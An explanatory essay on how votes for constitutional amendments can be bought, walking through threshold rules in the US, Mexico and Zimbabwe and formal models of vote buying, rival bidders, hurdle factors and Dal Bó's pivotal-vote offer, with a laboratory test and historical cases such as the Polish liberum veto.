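# Buying Legislative Supermajorities: Side Payments, Package Deals and Economic Leverage

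## What it means to buy a constitutional majority

On 18 June 2026 Zimbabwe's National Assembly voted 216 to 42 for a constitutional amendment that extends the terms of the president and the Assembly's own members from five years to seven. Can a two-thirds rule protect a constitution against someone able to pay for the votes?

Most constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws. A legislature passes an ordinary law when more members vote for it than against it. An amendment usually faces a higher threshold, commonly two-thirds. Any majority larger than half plus one is a supermajority. The higher threshold is meant to ensure that changes to the basic rules have wide support, including some from outside the government's ranks.

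Buying a constitutional majority means giving legislators something they value so that enough of them pass an amendment they would otherwise reject. The buyer may be a president who wants to stay in office, a foreign government, a company or a private person. Bentham, Rousseau, Hume and Mill all feared that a clever king or aristocrat could sway an assembly, as the economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2004) recalls in *Bribing Voters*, a mathematical study of committees under outside pressure. Dal Bó shows that, with the right offers, a committee will do things for a price that none of its members would accept alone. The common-sense belief that a group costs more to corrupt than one person can therefore be wrong. Common sense also suggests that two-thirds of a group costs more to corrupt than half of it.

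### How amendments pass

In the United States, an amendment normally starts in Congress and needs two-thirds of each house. In a full Congress, that is 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Article V*. Three-quarters of the states, 38 of 50, must then ratify the text, through their legislatures or through special conventions. The states are a real obstacle, having ratified 27 of the 33 amendments Congress has proposed, by the count in the annotated Constitution from the federal government's printer, GPO (2022). Two-thirds of the states can also call a convention to propose amendments, but they have never done so.

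The two-thirds required in Congress is a share of the members present, so a buyer can gain from absences as well as from votes. On 2 September 2026 the House voted 212 to 206 for an amendment fixing the Supreme Court at nine justices, but with 418 members voting the amendment needed 279 votes and failed (CBS News, *House rejects GOP constitutional amendment to limit Supreme Court to 9 justices*, 2026). A buyer could have secured its passage by turning 67 of the 206 opponents into supporters, or by persuading 100 of them to stay away, which would have left 318 members voting and made 212 votes enough.

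Mexico has a similar rule. Article 135 of its constitution, in Constitute's translation, *Mexico 1917 (rev. 2015)*, requires amendments to win two-thirds of the members present in Congress and then the approval of a majority of the state legislatures. If every seat is filled and every member attends, that means 334 of 500 deputies, 86 of 128 senators and 17 of 32 states. According to *Bargaining Among Partners*, by the constitutional scholar Camilo Saavedra Herrera (2026), no party could reach these numbers alone from 1988 until September 2024, so governments bargained with the opposition or gave up. A coalition of three parties has held the necessary majority since then. In October 2024 it barred the courts from reviewing constitutional amendments.

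Zimbabwe instead requires two-thirds of all members of each house, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The Speaker put the Assembly's threshold at 187 of 280 when he announced the June result, as Kamba (2026) reported for the ruling party, ZANU-PF, in *It's within the provisions of the Constitution*. In the Senate the bill needed 54 votes and got 75, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). The Assembly then approved the Senate's changes by 226 to 41, as Kamba (2026) reported in *#CAB3 progresses to the next stage*.

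Zimbabwe also requires steps outside the two chambers. The Speaker must publish the bill's exact text at least 90 days ahead, and Parliament must hold public meetings during that time, as Kubatana (2021) explained in *Constitution of Zimbabwe Amendment (No. 2) Bill unconstitutionally amended and fast-tracked*. The president then signs the bill or returns it with written reasons. If the president returns it, the Assembly must either change it to meet the objections or pass it again by two-thirds of all its members, according to I-CONnect's *Constitutional Circumvention and the Limits of Amendment Power*. The president's power to return a bill is a weak check when the bill lengthens the president's own term.

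Some amendments also need a majority of voters in a national referendum. The legal monitoring group Veritas says the 2026 act was one of these, because it extends terms past the constitutional maximum and applies the extension to people already in office. No referendum took place, so Veritas concludes in *CONSTITUTION WATCH 8/2026* (2026) that the act is not in force. The government maintains that it followed the proper process. The Constitutional Court heard two challenges on 18 November and reserved judgment, and others should come back before it in January 2027, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Court Challenges Renew Diaspora Scrutiny of the 2030 Amendment* (2026).

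### What a buyer can offer

Money is only the most obvious inducement. A buyer might offer a legislator any of these:

- Cash, or goods such as cars. Almost anyone with money can offer it, and in most countries it is a crime.
- Office, for instance a ministry, an embassy or a safe place on the party's list at the next election. Only someone who controls appointments can promise this, and there are never enough posts for a whole chamber.
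- Spending in the legislator's district, such as a road or a clinic. The benefit goes to voters, and the legislator takes the credit.
- Relief from prosecution, through a pardon, an amnesty or a case that prosecutors quietly drop. It costs the buyer little and appeals most to the legislators with the most to hide.
- A longer term in office.
- A change in another law that the legislator cares about more than the constitution. When legislators trade support in this way, each side backing something it dislikes to get something it wants more, the exchange is a logroll.
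- The withholding of a threatened harm. A large employer might let it be known that a factory will stay open if the measure passes.

Most of these are side payments, meaning things of value given in return for support, outside the measure itself. A longer term is not a side payment when the amendment itself grants it. The Zimbabwean act extends the terms of Parliament and local councils along with the president's, and it replaces the popular election of the president with a vote in Parliament, according to Xinhua's *Zimbabwean president signs constitutional amendment bill into law* (2026). Members therefore voted themselves two more years in office and the power to choose the president, which future candidates will want them to use in their favour. Whether the law treats an offer as a bribe is a separate matter from whether the offer works.

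### A committee of five

Suppose a committee of five can change its constitution only by a two-thirds vote. Two-thirds of five is a little over three, so a change needs four votes. Anna and Ben like the proposed change, while Carol, David and Emma dislike it. A buyer who wants the change must win over two of those three.

The blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal defeats a measure. Here it is two, since any two members who hold out leave only three votes in favour. In general it is the size of the body, minus the threshold, plus one, which gives 34 in a full US Senate, 146 in a full House and 94 in Zimbabwe's Assembly. The purpose of a higher threshold is to shrink the blocking minority, so that fewer honest or stubborn people are enough to stop a change.

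Each member also has a reservation price, the smallest payment for which he or she will vote yes. Anna and Ben have a price of zero, though they have good reason to hide it and ask for something. For the others, the price depends on two kinds of loss, which Dal Bó separates in his model. The outcome cost is what a legislator loses if the measure passes, however he or she voted, such as living in a worse-governed country or losing a seat that the measure would abolish. The voting cost is what a legislator loses by voting yes, whether or not the measure passes. It includes a bad conscience and, if constituents learn of the vote, defeat at the next election. Dal Bó adds that the voting cost depends on what constituents understand. It falls to zero if they cannot tell a bad measure from a good one, and if they are misinformed they may even reward the legislator for backing a bad one.

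Suppose Carol cares only about the outcome and would lose 100 if the measure passed, while David cares only about how his vote looks and would lose 100 by voting yes. The buyer offers each of them 20 for a yes vote, payable whatever the result. Anna and Ben are sure to vote yes, so when Carol or David decides, two, three or four of the other members will be in favour.

| Other members voting yes | What one more yes vote changes | Carol's gain from voting yes | David's gain from voting yes |
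|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing: the measure fails anyway | +20 | −80 |
| 3 | The measure passes instead of failing | −80 | −80 |
| 4 | Nothing: the measure passes anyway | +20 | −80 |

David refuses in every row, but Carol refuses only in the middle row, where her vote is pivotal, meaning it decides the result. In the other two rows, she keeps or loses her 100 however she votes, so she may as well take the 20.

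Carol does not know which row she is in, so her answer depends on her guess about the others. For a simple offer of this kind,

reservation price = voting cost + (chance of being pivotal × outcome cost).

If she thinks that David and Emma are each as likely to vote yes as no, the chance that exactly one of them votes yes is one half, so her price is 50 and she turns down the 20. If she thinks that each will vote yes nine times in ten, the chance falls to 0.18, so her price is 18 and she accepts. Her price is also 18 if she thinks that each will vote no nine times in ten, because the measure then looks likely to fail and her vote again seems unlikely to matter. David's price is 100 in every case. If Emma, like most real legislators, has both kinds of cost, with a voting cost of 40 and an outcome cost of 100, she would want 90 in the uncertain case and 58 in the other two. Her price never falls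 below her voting cost, however settled the result appears.

Talk about the likely result can therefore weaken some legislators' resistance at no cost to the buyer. Two months before the Zimbabwean vote, Patrick Chinamasa, ZANU-PF's treasurer-general, told a rally that the bill was a "done deal", as allAfrica reported. Whatever he intended, a legislator like Carol who believed him had less reason to hold out, while one like David had as much reason as before.

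Cash for a yes vote can make up for a member's loss from the outcome or from the vote itself. The seven-year term goes to every Zimbabwean member if the act stands, including those who voted no. It reduces the loss from the outcome, and may turn it into a gain, but it does not reward voting yes or help a member who fears the voters' anger.

Mexico had a clear case of outcome cost in March 2026. President Claudia Sheinbaum proposed cutting public money for parties and removing the 32 Senate seats filled by proportional representation. The two small parties allied with hers depended on both. With 494 deputies taking part, the bill needed 330 votes but got only 259, with 234 against. Saavedra Herrera records this as the first time the allies had broken ranks on a presidential initiative. Six days later the government sent Congress a narrower bill without those cuts. The allies removed one more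 clause, on the timing of a recall vote, and let the rest through. Sheinbaum lowered their outcome cost by changing the bill, though another president might have tried to pay them to accept the original.

### Other ways to get the votes

Three other methods can produce the same majority, and they leave different traces and call for different defences.

A party can win more seats, which changes who sits in the chamber but not each member's price. In Mexico's 2024 elections, the governing party, MORENA, and its allies won a majority of the votes but not a supermajority. By law, a party's share of deputies can exceed its share of the vote by at most eight percentage points. Because this limit applies to each party separately, the allies could spread their winning candidates across the three parties. Each party stayed within the limit, although the bloc's combined surplus was more than double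 it, and the electoral authorities accepted this. In the Senate, where no such limit applied, the bloc gained the missing votes through defection and co-optation. That is closer to buying, although Saavedra Herrera names no price, and a senator can also change sides out of conviction.

A buyer can bribe electors, either to elect friendly legislators or to win a referendum. Electors are numerous and usually vote in secret. Dal Bó points out that a buyer could still promise money according to the share of yes votes, but would probably have to advertise the promise in the mass media to reach enough people, which is difficult when the offer is illegal. A referendum requirement therefore adds a group of sellers who are much harder to deal with privately.

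A government can also coerce legislators by threatening to punish those who refuse, instead of paying those who agree. In May 2026 Zimbabwe's justice minister, Ziyambi Ziyambi, said that ZANU-PF legislators who broke ranks over the bill could be recalled and so lose their seats, and he ruled out a secret ballot. In June a provincial minister said that he and the state security minister were tracking members' activities and the meetings they attended. In the arithmetic above, if avoiding the punishment is worth 60 to Emma, her price falls from 90 to 30 when the result is uncertain, and she votes yes without payment when it looks settled.

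A buyer who offers a payment spends money when the legislator says yes, while a buyer who makes a threat loses something only if she says no and the threat has to be carried out. One person can therefore threaten a whole chamber at little expense, as long as the members believe the threat. The factory owner in the list of inducements does both, since an offer to keep a plant open is also a threat to close it.

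Real cases mix these methods. Zimbabwe's legislators voted in the open, under threat of recall, on a bill that lengthened their own terms. A court applicant also alleged gifts of cars and cash, as reported in The Zimbabwean's *Chivayo CAB 3 'bribes' backfire* (2026). ZANU-PF members had party loyalty as a further reason to vote yes. The tally of 216 does not show which members wanted the amendment and which wanted the extra two years or were afraid to refuse.

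## How the price of a coalition rises with the threshold

A buyer has little choice about whom to approach in a committee of five but plenty in a full-sized chamber, where the price depends on how strongly members object and whether anyone is bidding against the buyer. In a hypothetical 100-seat chamber, 45 members already support an amendment and 55 oppose it. The mildest opponent has a reservation price of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 55. These prices cover only the cost to a member of casting the vote, so they don't depend on the result members expect.

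### One buyer and no rival

A buyer who knows every price and has no competitor starts with the cheapest opponent and works upwards. An ordinary majority of 51 votes requires buying six opponents, who cost 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. A two-thirds majority of 67 votes requires 22 opponents and costs 253, and a three-quarters majority requires 30 and costs 465.

Raising the threshold from 51 to 67 adds less than a third to the number of votes required but multiplies the total price by twelve, because each additional opponent costs more than the last. The 51st vote costs 6, the 67th costs 22 and the 75th costs 30. When prices climb steadily, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of opponents needed. The price therefore depends heavily on how many supporters the last election produced. If it had produced 66, a buyer under the two-thirds rule would need only the cheapest opponent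 in the chamber.

Snyder's *On Buying Legislatures* (1991) works out whom such a buyer pays. He places legislators along a line from left to right, and each loses more the further policy lies from his or her own position. A lobbyist wants to move policy to the right. Members nearer to the new policy than to the old one will vote for the move without payment. Members far to the left would want a great deal, and under majority rule the lobbyist does not need their votes. The lobbyist therefore pays members in between, and pays the most to those who are slightly opposed.

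In Snyder's formula, each payment is proportional to the member's distance from the midpoint between the old policy and the new one. Suppose the members are spread evenly along a line one unit long, with the median member at 0, and a lobbyist wants to move policy from 0 to 0.2. The midpoint is 0.1, so for a bare majority the lobbyist pays the tenth of the chamber between 0 and 0.1. Under a two-thirds rule, the lobbyist must also pay the next sixth of the chamber, to the left of 0. The total cost is then about seven times as large, and the most expensive member costs 2.7 times as much as before. A higher threshold also means the buyer must win over members with real convictions as well as waverers, and some of them may refuse any sum or report the offer.

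Snyder also considers a lobbyist who does not know each member's price and must offer everyone the same amount. In the chamber of 100, that amount must be enough to win over the most expensive member the buyer needs, and the 45 supporters will take it too. A bare majority then costs 51 × 6 = 306 and two-thirds costs 67 × 22 = 1,474. This buyer pays more for 51 votes than a buyer who knows every price pays for 67. A president with party whips usually knows the members better than an outside company does, and so can buy votes for less.

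### A rival who bids last

In the single-buyer case above, nobody could outbid the buyer once a member had agreed. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder 1996) adds a rival buyer, who will pay legislators to keep things as they are. The buyer who wants change makes offers first. The rival sees them and makes counter-offers, and members then vote for whichever side leaves them better off. Let W be the rival's valuation, the most it would spend to keep the constitution unchanged. Suppose first that members are indifferent to the amendment, so that a member takes the higher offer, and a member with no offer votes no.

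If the threshold is 51 and the buyer pays exactly 51 members, the rival can defeat the amendment by winning over any one of them, so the buyer must give each member at least W, for a total of 51 W. If the buyer pays 52 members, the rival must win over two. Any two payments must then add up to at least W, so half of W each is enough, and the total drops to 26 W.

In general, suppose the buyer pays m members under a threshold of q. The rival has to turn m − q + 1 of them, and will pick the cheapest. There is no point in paying one member more than another, because the rival would simply leave the expensive one alone. The best offers are therefore equal, at W / (m − q + 1) each, and the buyer's bill is

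cost = m × W / (m − q + 1).

The same expression equals W + (q − 1) × W / (m − q + 1), which falls with each additional member paid, so paying everyone is cheapest. In a chamber of n members, that costs n × W / (n − q + 1), where the denominator is the size of the blocking minority.

| Members paid, out of 100 | 51 votes needed | 67 votes needed | 75 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 W | – | – |
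| 67 | 3.9 W | 67 W | – |
| 75 | 3.0 W | 8.3 W | 75 W |
| 90 | 2.3 W | 3.8 W | 5.6 W |
| 100 | 2.0 W | 2.9 W | 3.8 W |

"Supermajority" can describe either a voting rule or a coalition here. The columns are rules, two of which require a supermajority. The rows are coalitions, and a buyer may choose to assemble a supermajority even when the rule requires only 51 votes. A chamber could vote 100 to 0 for a measure none of its members cared about, because the buyer found it cheaper to pay them all than to pay fewer. In June 2026 the Zimbabwean amendment passed the National Assembly with 29 votes to spare, so an opponent would have had to turn 30 members to stop it. A buyer who expected a counter-attack would want a margin like that, though it could also have other causes.

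If the buyer values winning enough, it pays the full price of the coalition, and the rival spends nothing because it cannot afford to break the coalition. If the valuation is too low, the buyer does not bid. The rival pays nothing in either case, but its potential counteroffer determines the price.

For indifferent members, raising the threshold from 51 to 67 increases the bill from 2 W to 2.9 W, or a little under 50%. By contrast, the single buyer's bill rose twelvefold because that buyer had to win over members with stronger and stronger objections. In large chambers the bill for indifferent members is close to 2 W for a simple majority, 3 W for two-thirds and 4 W for three-quarters.

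Every one of these figures is a multiple of W, so the rule raises a buyer's costs only in proportion to what others will pay to keep the constitution. If nobody will pay, the rule adds no cost. The people who would lose most from a bad amendment are often ordinary citizens, each with a small stake and no easy way to pool their money, and paying a legislator to vote no is usually as illegal as paying for a yes. W may therefore be much smaller than the constitution's value to the public. A buyer made very rich by AI might also be able to pay three times W as easily as twice W.

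### Members who mind how they vote

Real legislators are seldom indifferent. If each has a voting cost, the buyer must cover that cost as well as match the rival. Adding a member still reduces what the buyer must pay each of the others, but it also adds another voting cost to cover. Suppose W is 1,000, 51 of 100 votes are needed, and every member has a voting cost of 80. A coalition of 51 costs 51 × (1,000 + 80) = 55,080. Paying all 100 members costs 100 × (20 + 80) = 10,000. Paying 75 costs 75 × (40 + 80) = 9,000, the lowest total for any coalition size. If the voting cost doubles to 160, the best coalition shrinks to 68. If the voting cost stays at 80 but the rival's valuation rises to 4,000, the buyer again does best by paying everyone.

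The same method gives a price for the chamber with 45 supporters and 55 opponents when a rival will spend up to 100. Suppose the supporters favour the amendment so slightly that they would switch for any better offer.

| Votes needed | Cost with no rival | Best coalition against a rival with 100 | Cost against that rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 21 | 65 | 643 |
| 67 | 253 | 80 | 1,201 |
| 75 | 465 | 87 | 1,572 |

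A bare majority costs more with this rival than three-quarters of the chamber costs without one. The buyer also has to pay the 45 supporters, whom a lone buyer could leave unpaid, because unpaid supporters are the easiest for the rival to win over. Groseclose and Snyder call a coalition in which every member is paid a flooded coalition. The buyer can safely leave supporters unpaid only if their support is too firm for the rival to afford to win them over.

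Groseclose and Snyder concluded that coalitions of the smallest winning size should be rare. They had also stated a condition that must hold whenever a buyer stops at the bare minimum. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, analyzed their model with a finite number of voters and showed that this was a mistake, because a buyer can stop there without the condition holding. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the counterexample but replied that the condition is necessary if the buyer leaves at least one coalition member unpaid. They also read another of Banks's results as support for their main claim. The dispute is about exactly when a buyer stops at the minimum, and it does not affect the arithmetic above.

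### Several chambers

An amendment usually has to pass more than one body. Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, model such cases by assuming that legislators have no preferences of their own. The voting rules then reduce to a single number, the hurdle factor, which is the multiple of the rival's valuation that the first buyer must spend to make a coalition safe (Le Breton and Zaporozhets 2008, *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty*).

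*Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) sets out a definition of the hurdle factor that covers any voting rule. The factor is the smallest sum of money that can be divided among the members so that every group able to block the measure holds at least 1 in total. Under majority rule with three members it is 3/2, since any two members can block and the smallest sum gives each member 1/2. Under unanimity each member can block alone, so each must hold 1 and the factor equals the number of members.

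The United Nations Security Council combines the two principles. A resolution needs nine of the 15 members' votes, including those of all five permanent members. Each permanent member can block a resolution alone, so each must hold 1. The other ten can block only if seven of them withhold their votes, so each needs to hold only 1/7. The hurdle factor is therefore 5 + 10/7, or about 6.4.

The calculation changes if legislators care whether the measure passes. For three members who all want the reform strongly enough, Le Breton and colleagues find that the cost of the coalition falls from 1.5 W to W. The cost goes no lower because the rival can bid for all three at once. If all three accept, none of them is pivotal, so each takes the larger sum.

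In a two-chamber legislature, the rival has to stop the measure in only one chamber, and money that the buyer spends in the Senate does nothing to secure the House. The buyer must therefore protect each chamber against the whole of W, so the two chambers' hurdle factors add up. Leaving aside any presidential veto, passing a measure by simple majority in both chambers costs about 2W + 2W = 4W.

The same steps give a rough price of 21 W for a US amendment, five times that of an ordinary vote, and most of it comes from the states. The House contributes 435/146 W and the Senate 100/34 W, each a little under 3 W. Thirteen states can block ratification by refusing, so the buyer must make it cost the rival at least W/13 to stop each state. A state legislature with two chambers has a hurdle factor of about 4, so securing one state costs about 4/13 of W and securing all 50 costs about 15 W. Mexico's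 price is about 10 W because its state legislatures have a single chamber and only 17 of 32 must ratify. Zimbabwe has two houses and no states to ratify, so its price is about 6 W.

These totals are back-of-envelope calculations, not published estimates. They assume that every member is indifferent and present, that every state chamber decides by simple majority, and that the rival sees all the offers before replying. They also treat each legislator as a separate seller, which is unrealistic when a party votes as a bloc. The ranking of the totals is more reliable than the amounts, and it suggests that requiring ratification by many separate bodies adds far more to a buyer's costs than raising the threshold from half to two-thirds.

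An extra chamber can also affect which rules legislators choose. Myerson and Diermeier suppose that each chamber chooses its internal rules to get as much as it can from buyers. If the rest of the process already costs 3 W, a chamber that raises its own hurdle factor from 1 to 2 adds a quarter to the buyer's total. With no other chamber to pay, the same increase doubles the total and drives away many more buyers. A second chamber or a presidential veto can therefore encourage legislators to adopt supermajority rules, while members of a single chamber may prefer to hand power to a leader. In this model, a high threshold can benefit legislators who sell their votes, as well as people who want to prevent vote buying.

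Adding a chamber may not always raise the price of a coalition. *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms* (Facchini and Testa, 2016) considers lawmakers who face a strict deadline while a lobby and the electorate want opposite things. It finds that a second chamber might weaken the lawmakers' bargaining power under those conditions. Amendments seldom face a deadline as strict as a state budget's, but a legislature near the end of its term does.

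### A test with students

Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, tested the model with people playing for money. In the sessions with seven legislators, 162 students from two universities in Zurich played in pairs, one as the buyer who wanted a change and the other as the rival who opposed it. The legislators were computer programs that voted for whichever side gave them more, and four of the seven votes were enough to win. The change was worth 300 points to the buyer, and the status quo was worth 12, 60 or 180 points to the rival. The programs were biased against the change, either slightly (half a point) or strongly (19.5 points).

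Eighty-two of the students played with the buyer bidding first, as in the theory, and 80 played with both sides bidding at once. The predictions in the table are for the buyer-first version.

| Rival's prize and members' opposition | Members paid: predicted | Buyer first | Both at once | Points offered: predicted | Buyer first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, slight | 7 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 25 | 69 | 99 |
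| 12, strong | 4 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 128 | 149 | 138 |
| 60, slight | 7 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 109 | 126 | 119 |
| 60, strong | 6 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 238 | 141 | 162 |
| 180, strong | 0 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 0 | 18 | 122 |

Students who bid first did buy more members than they needed, and stronger opposition shrank their coalitions. The averages often differed from the exact predictions. When the rival's prize was 60 and opposition was strong, about a third of buyers offered nothing, although a safe coalition would have cost 238 and earned them 300. The buyers who won in that case held 6.2 votes on average, close to the predicted six. When the rival's prize was 180, a safe coalition would have cost about 450, and nearly all buyers rightly stayed out. Across these five cases, the theory explained 42% of the variation in how many members buyers paid and 21% of the variation in how much they offered.

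The students' equal payments were less convincing evidence of strategic reasoning. Between 85% and 100% of buyers who made several offers gave identical members nearly equal sums. But when three of the seven members favoured the change and four opposed it, the right payments were unequal, and only about a third of buyers offered them. Fehrler and Schneider suspect that buyers made many of the earlier equal offers for convenience, not because they had reasoned about weak spots in their coalitions.

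Buyers also lost votes they should have won. In theory they could always win in the first four cases in the table, but they won between 49% and 80% of the time. Although buyers' mistakes were the main cause, in over a third of the rivals' unexpected victories the rival had paid more than the prize was worth. A real defender of a constitution, with more than money at stake, might do the same, so a cautious buyer would have to allow for it.

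Every game used a bare majority, so the experiment did not test a two-thirds rule. The programs also could not refuse a payment out of conscience. The experiment still gives some reason to believe that people with money to spend will see the advantage of buying more votes than they need.

### Who bids last

The rival's advantage in the model comes from bidding last. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman objected in 2001 that this order is artificial, since both sides can approach legislators at the same time. Groseclose and Snyder had argued that whoever wants change naturally goes first, because a proposal has to exist before anyone can organise against it. They added that a coalition which must hold together over several sessions gives opponents time to respond. Constitutional amendments fit that description better than most bills. Zimbabwe's 90-day notice period, for example,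 gives opponents time to organise. The description fits poorly when payments are made in secret on the last night, because opponents have little time to respond.

If both sides bid at once, the rival cannot see the buyer's offers and target the members who are cheapest to win over, so the buyer can risk a cheaper coalition. Fehrler and Schneider calculated the best strategies for a vote with three nearly indifferent legislators and a rival's prize of 2. A buyer who goes first should pay all three, for a total of 5. A buyer who bids simultaneously should pay 2.25 members and spend 2.25 on average, and should win almost every time. In the laboratory, simultaneous buyers paid slightly fewer members than buyers who went first, 2.4 against 2.7, but spent as much.

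With seven legislators, students who bid simultaneously still bought oversized coalitions, averaging more than four members in every case in the table. They bought an average of 4.4 members even where a buyer who went first should have given up, and they won nearly half of those contests. The theory predicted their behaviour much less well, explaining 10% of the variation in the number of members paid and 3% of the variation in the amounts.

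In papers of 2008 and 2009 that Le Breton and colleagues summarise, Eddie Dekel, Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky model vote buying in which neither side is guaranteed the last offer. The two sides take turns raising their offers until one stops. If budgets are fixed, the winner is the side with the larger sum of its budget and half the total value that legislators place on voting its way. If legislators are indifferent, the side with the larger budget wins, so a buyer needs only slightly more than its rival instead of twice as much. If budgets are not the limit, the result depends on how much each side values winning and on the preferences of a group of legislators near the median.

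Their analysis covers only simple majorities. But suppose such bidding drives every indifferent member's price to the same level. Under a bare majority, the buyer would then need 51 members at that price and the rival 50, so the two would need about equal budgets. Under a two-thirds rule, the buyer would need 67 and the rival only 34, so the buyer would still need about twice the rival's budget, even though nobody has the last word.

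### Cheaper to block

A higher threshold makes a measure easier to block. Suppose 75 of 100 members support an amendment. To defeat it, an opponent must get 25 of them to change sides under a bare majority rule, nine under a two-thirds rule, or one under a three-quarters rule. If the supporters' prices for changing sides are 1, 2, 3 and so on, defeat costs 325 under the bare majority rule and 45 under the two-thirds rule.

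The blocker may also have to make its offers first, knowing that the buyer can respond with its own. It must then spend what the other side would pay, multiplied by a number that Le Breton and colleagues call the dual hurdle factor. In a chamber of 100 indifferent members, this factor is 100 divided by the threshold, or about 2.0 under a bare majority and 1.5 under two-thirds. In the Security Council it is exactly 1. The other side would have to win back all five permanent members, so the blocker only needs to divide what that side would pay among them.

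Alexander Hamilton argued against high thresholds in 1787, in Federalist No. 22, one of the essays defending the proposed US constitution. Under the Articles of Confederation, which the constitution was to replace, major decisions needed the votes of nine of the 13 states. Hamilton imagined a war in which the country needed peace but its ally wanted to keep fighting. The ally could block peace by bribery much more easily if peace needed two-thirds of the votes rather than a simple majority, because it would have to corrupt fewer people. Hamilton thought that requiring unanimity, or close to it, in practice gave power to a small and possibly corrupt faction, though supporters saw the rule as a safeguard. He complained that when a few states failed to send delegates, a single vote could stop Congress, as in the Polish parliament.

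In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, the liberum veto let any one deputy break up the parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything it had passed in that session. A deputy first did this in 1652. In the 18th century foreign governments, including Russia and Prussia, paid deputies to use the veto whenever a Sejm threatened to strengthen the state. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm completed its business. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty to preserve the Polish constitution, including the veto.

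Under unanimity, a blocker needs to buy only the cheapest member of the assembly. A larger assembly is therefore easier to block, because it is more likely to contain somebody poor, angry or indebted enough to sell. A buyer who wants to pass a reform, by contrast, has to satisfy every member. Polish reformers eventually got around the unanimity rule by convening the Sejm as a confederation, a form of assembly that decided by majority. On 3 May 1791, while many opponents were still away for Easter, they passed a new constitution that abolished the veto. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided the whole country between them.

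Hamilton was thinking of decisions that a government cannot put off, such as making peace. Blocking an amendment usually does less damage, because the country can go on under its existing constitution. This is the argument for making amendments expensive to pass, even though that makes them cheap to block. The argument is weaker when a group profits from a fault in the constitution, because the group needs only a third of the chamber to protect it.

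Someone who buys 67 votes in a 100-seat legislature to change the constitution afterwards needs only 34 to block a repeal, so the rule that made the amendment expensive also makes it hard to reverse. In Zimbabwe, if the courts uphold the seven-year terms, 94 members of the Assembly will be enough to block a return to five-year terms.

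## Offers that make votes almost free

In the committee of five, Carol turned down 20 only because her vote might decide the result. Dal Bó devised an offer that removes that reason, and the buyer hardly ever has to pay it.

### The developer's offer

Three neighbours own a green space and decide by majority vote whether to sell it. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. Each neighbour would lose 100 from the sale, so without an offer all three would vote no. The developer promises each of them a penny for a yes vote, plus another 100 if that vote is decisive.

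| Other neighbours voting yes | If this neighbour votes no | If this neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (no sale) | +0.01 (no sale) |
| 1 | 0 (no sale) | +0.01 (sale, and the extra 100 covers the loss) |
| 2 | −100 (sale) | −99.99 (sale) |

Voting yes is a penny better in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes. Two votes would have been enough, so nobody's vote was decisive, and the developer keeps her promise by paying three pennies in total. The neighbours lose 300 between them. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a neighbour who has agreed to vote no still gains a penny by voting yes. A single owner would have asked for at least 100.

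The same offer works in a chamber of 100 where a measure needs 67 votes and each member would lose 100 if it passed. The buyer makes the offer to 68 members, who all vote yes. None of them is pivotal, so the buyer pays 68 pennies in total, compared with 52 under a bare majority. Dal Bó proves the result for a committee of any size and any rule short of unanimity. If his assumptions hold, a two-thirds rule protects a constitution no better than a bare majority does. Under unanimity every yes vote is pivotal, so the buyer owes all 100 members their full loss, 10,000 in total.

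The buyer could just as well make the offer to 80 members or to all 100. The same cheap bribery can therefore produce a narrow win or a landslide, so the size of a majority is poor evidence of what it cost the buyer.

### What the offer depends on

Members must believe the promise. If exactly 67 of them voted yes, the buyer would owe 6,700, and no court would make her pay a bribe. Dal Bó assumes she would pay, because a large company that deals with one legislature after another would want a reputation for paying. Someone who wants a single amendment may have no such reputation. Members must also find it plausible that she has the 6,700, even though she expects to keep it, so the offer suits a rich buyer much better than a poor one.

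She must also be able to tell which votes were decisive and reward them differently. If she can only offer a fixed sum for a yes vote, or a fixed sum if the measure passes, she has to compensate two of the three neighbours in full to be certain of winning. In the chamber of 100, that means paying 67 members a total of 6,700. One argument for secret ballots is that they would keep her from identifying the decisive votes.

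Dal Bó's neighbours object only to the sale itself, so they have no voting cost. Suppose each member of the chamber also has a voting cost of 40. The buyer must then pay 40 for each yes vote, or 2,720 for 68 members, but she still avoids compensating them for the outcome cost. A government may be able to remove much of the voting cost. Dal Bó suggests that it could make the conditional promise to whole districts by offering them public projects. Constituents would then see a yes vote as necessary to get the project and would not punish the member who cast it.

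Members could raise the price of their votes as high as they liked by signing binding contracts to fine anyone who voted yes. Few have the money for such contracts or the means to enforce them, though a disciplined party might provide both. Dal Bó also considers letting members vote secretly, before the main vote, on switching to unanimity. This option is enough to stop the buyer from winning the vote for free, because each member gains by making himself pivotal. If the switch needs everyone's agreement, however, the buyer can block it by compensating one member. If any single member can force the switch, the buyer has to compensate them all, but every member can then veto any proposal.

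Some members may refuse money altogether. If 33 do, a buyer who needs 67 votes must win every remaining member. Each of those votes is then pivotal, and the price jumps to 6,700. If only 32 refuse, she has one member to spare, and the price falls back to pennies. Under a bare majority rule, 49 members would have to refuse to have the same effect. In this model, a two-thirds rule therefore protects a constitution, provided that about a third of the chamber refuses money.

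| Chamber of 100, each member losing 100 from the outcome | 51 votes needed | 67 votes needed | 100 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Dal Bó's assumptions hold | under 1 | under 1 | 10,000 |
| Buyer cannot reward decisive votes differently | 5,100 | 6,700 | 10,000 |
| Members also have a voting cost of 40 | 2,080 | 2,720 | 14,000 |
| 33 members refuse any payment | under 1 | 6,700 | impossible |

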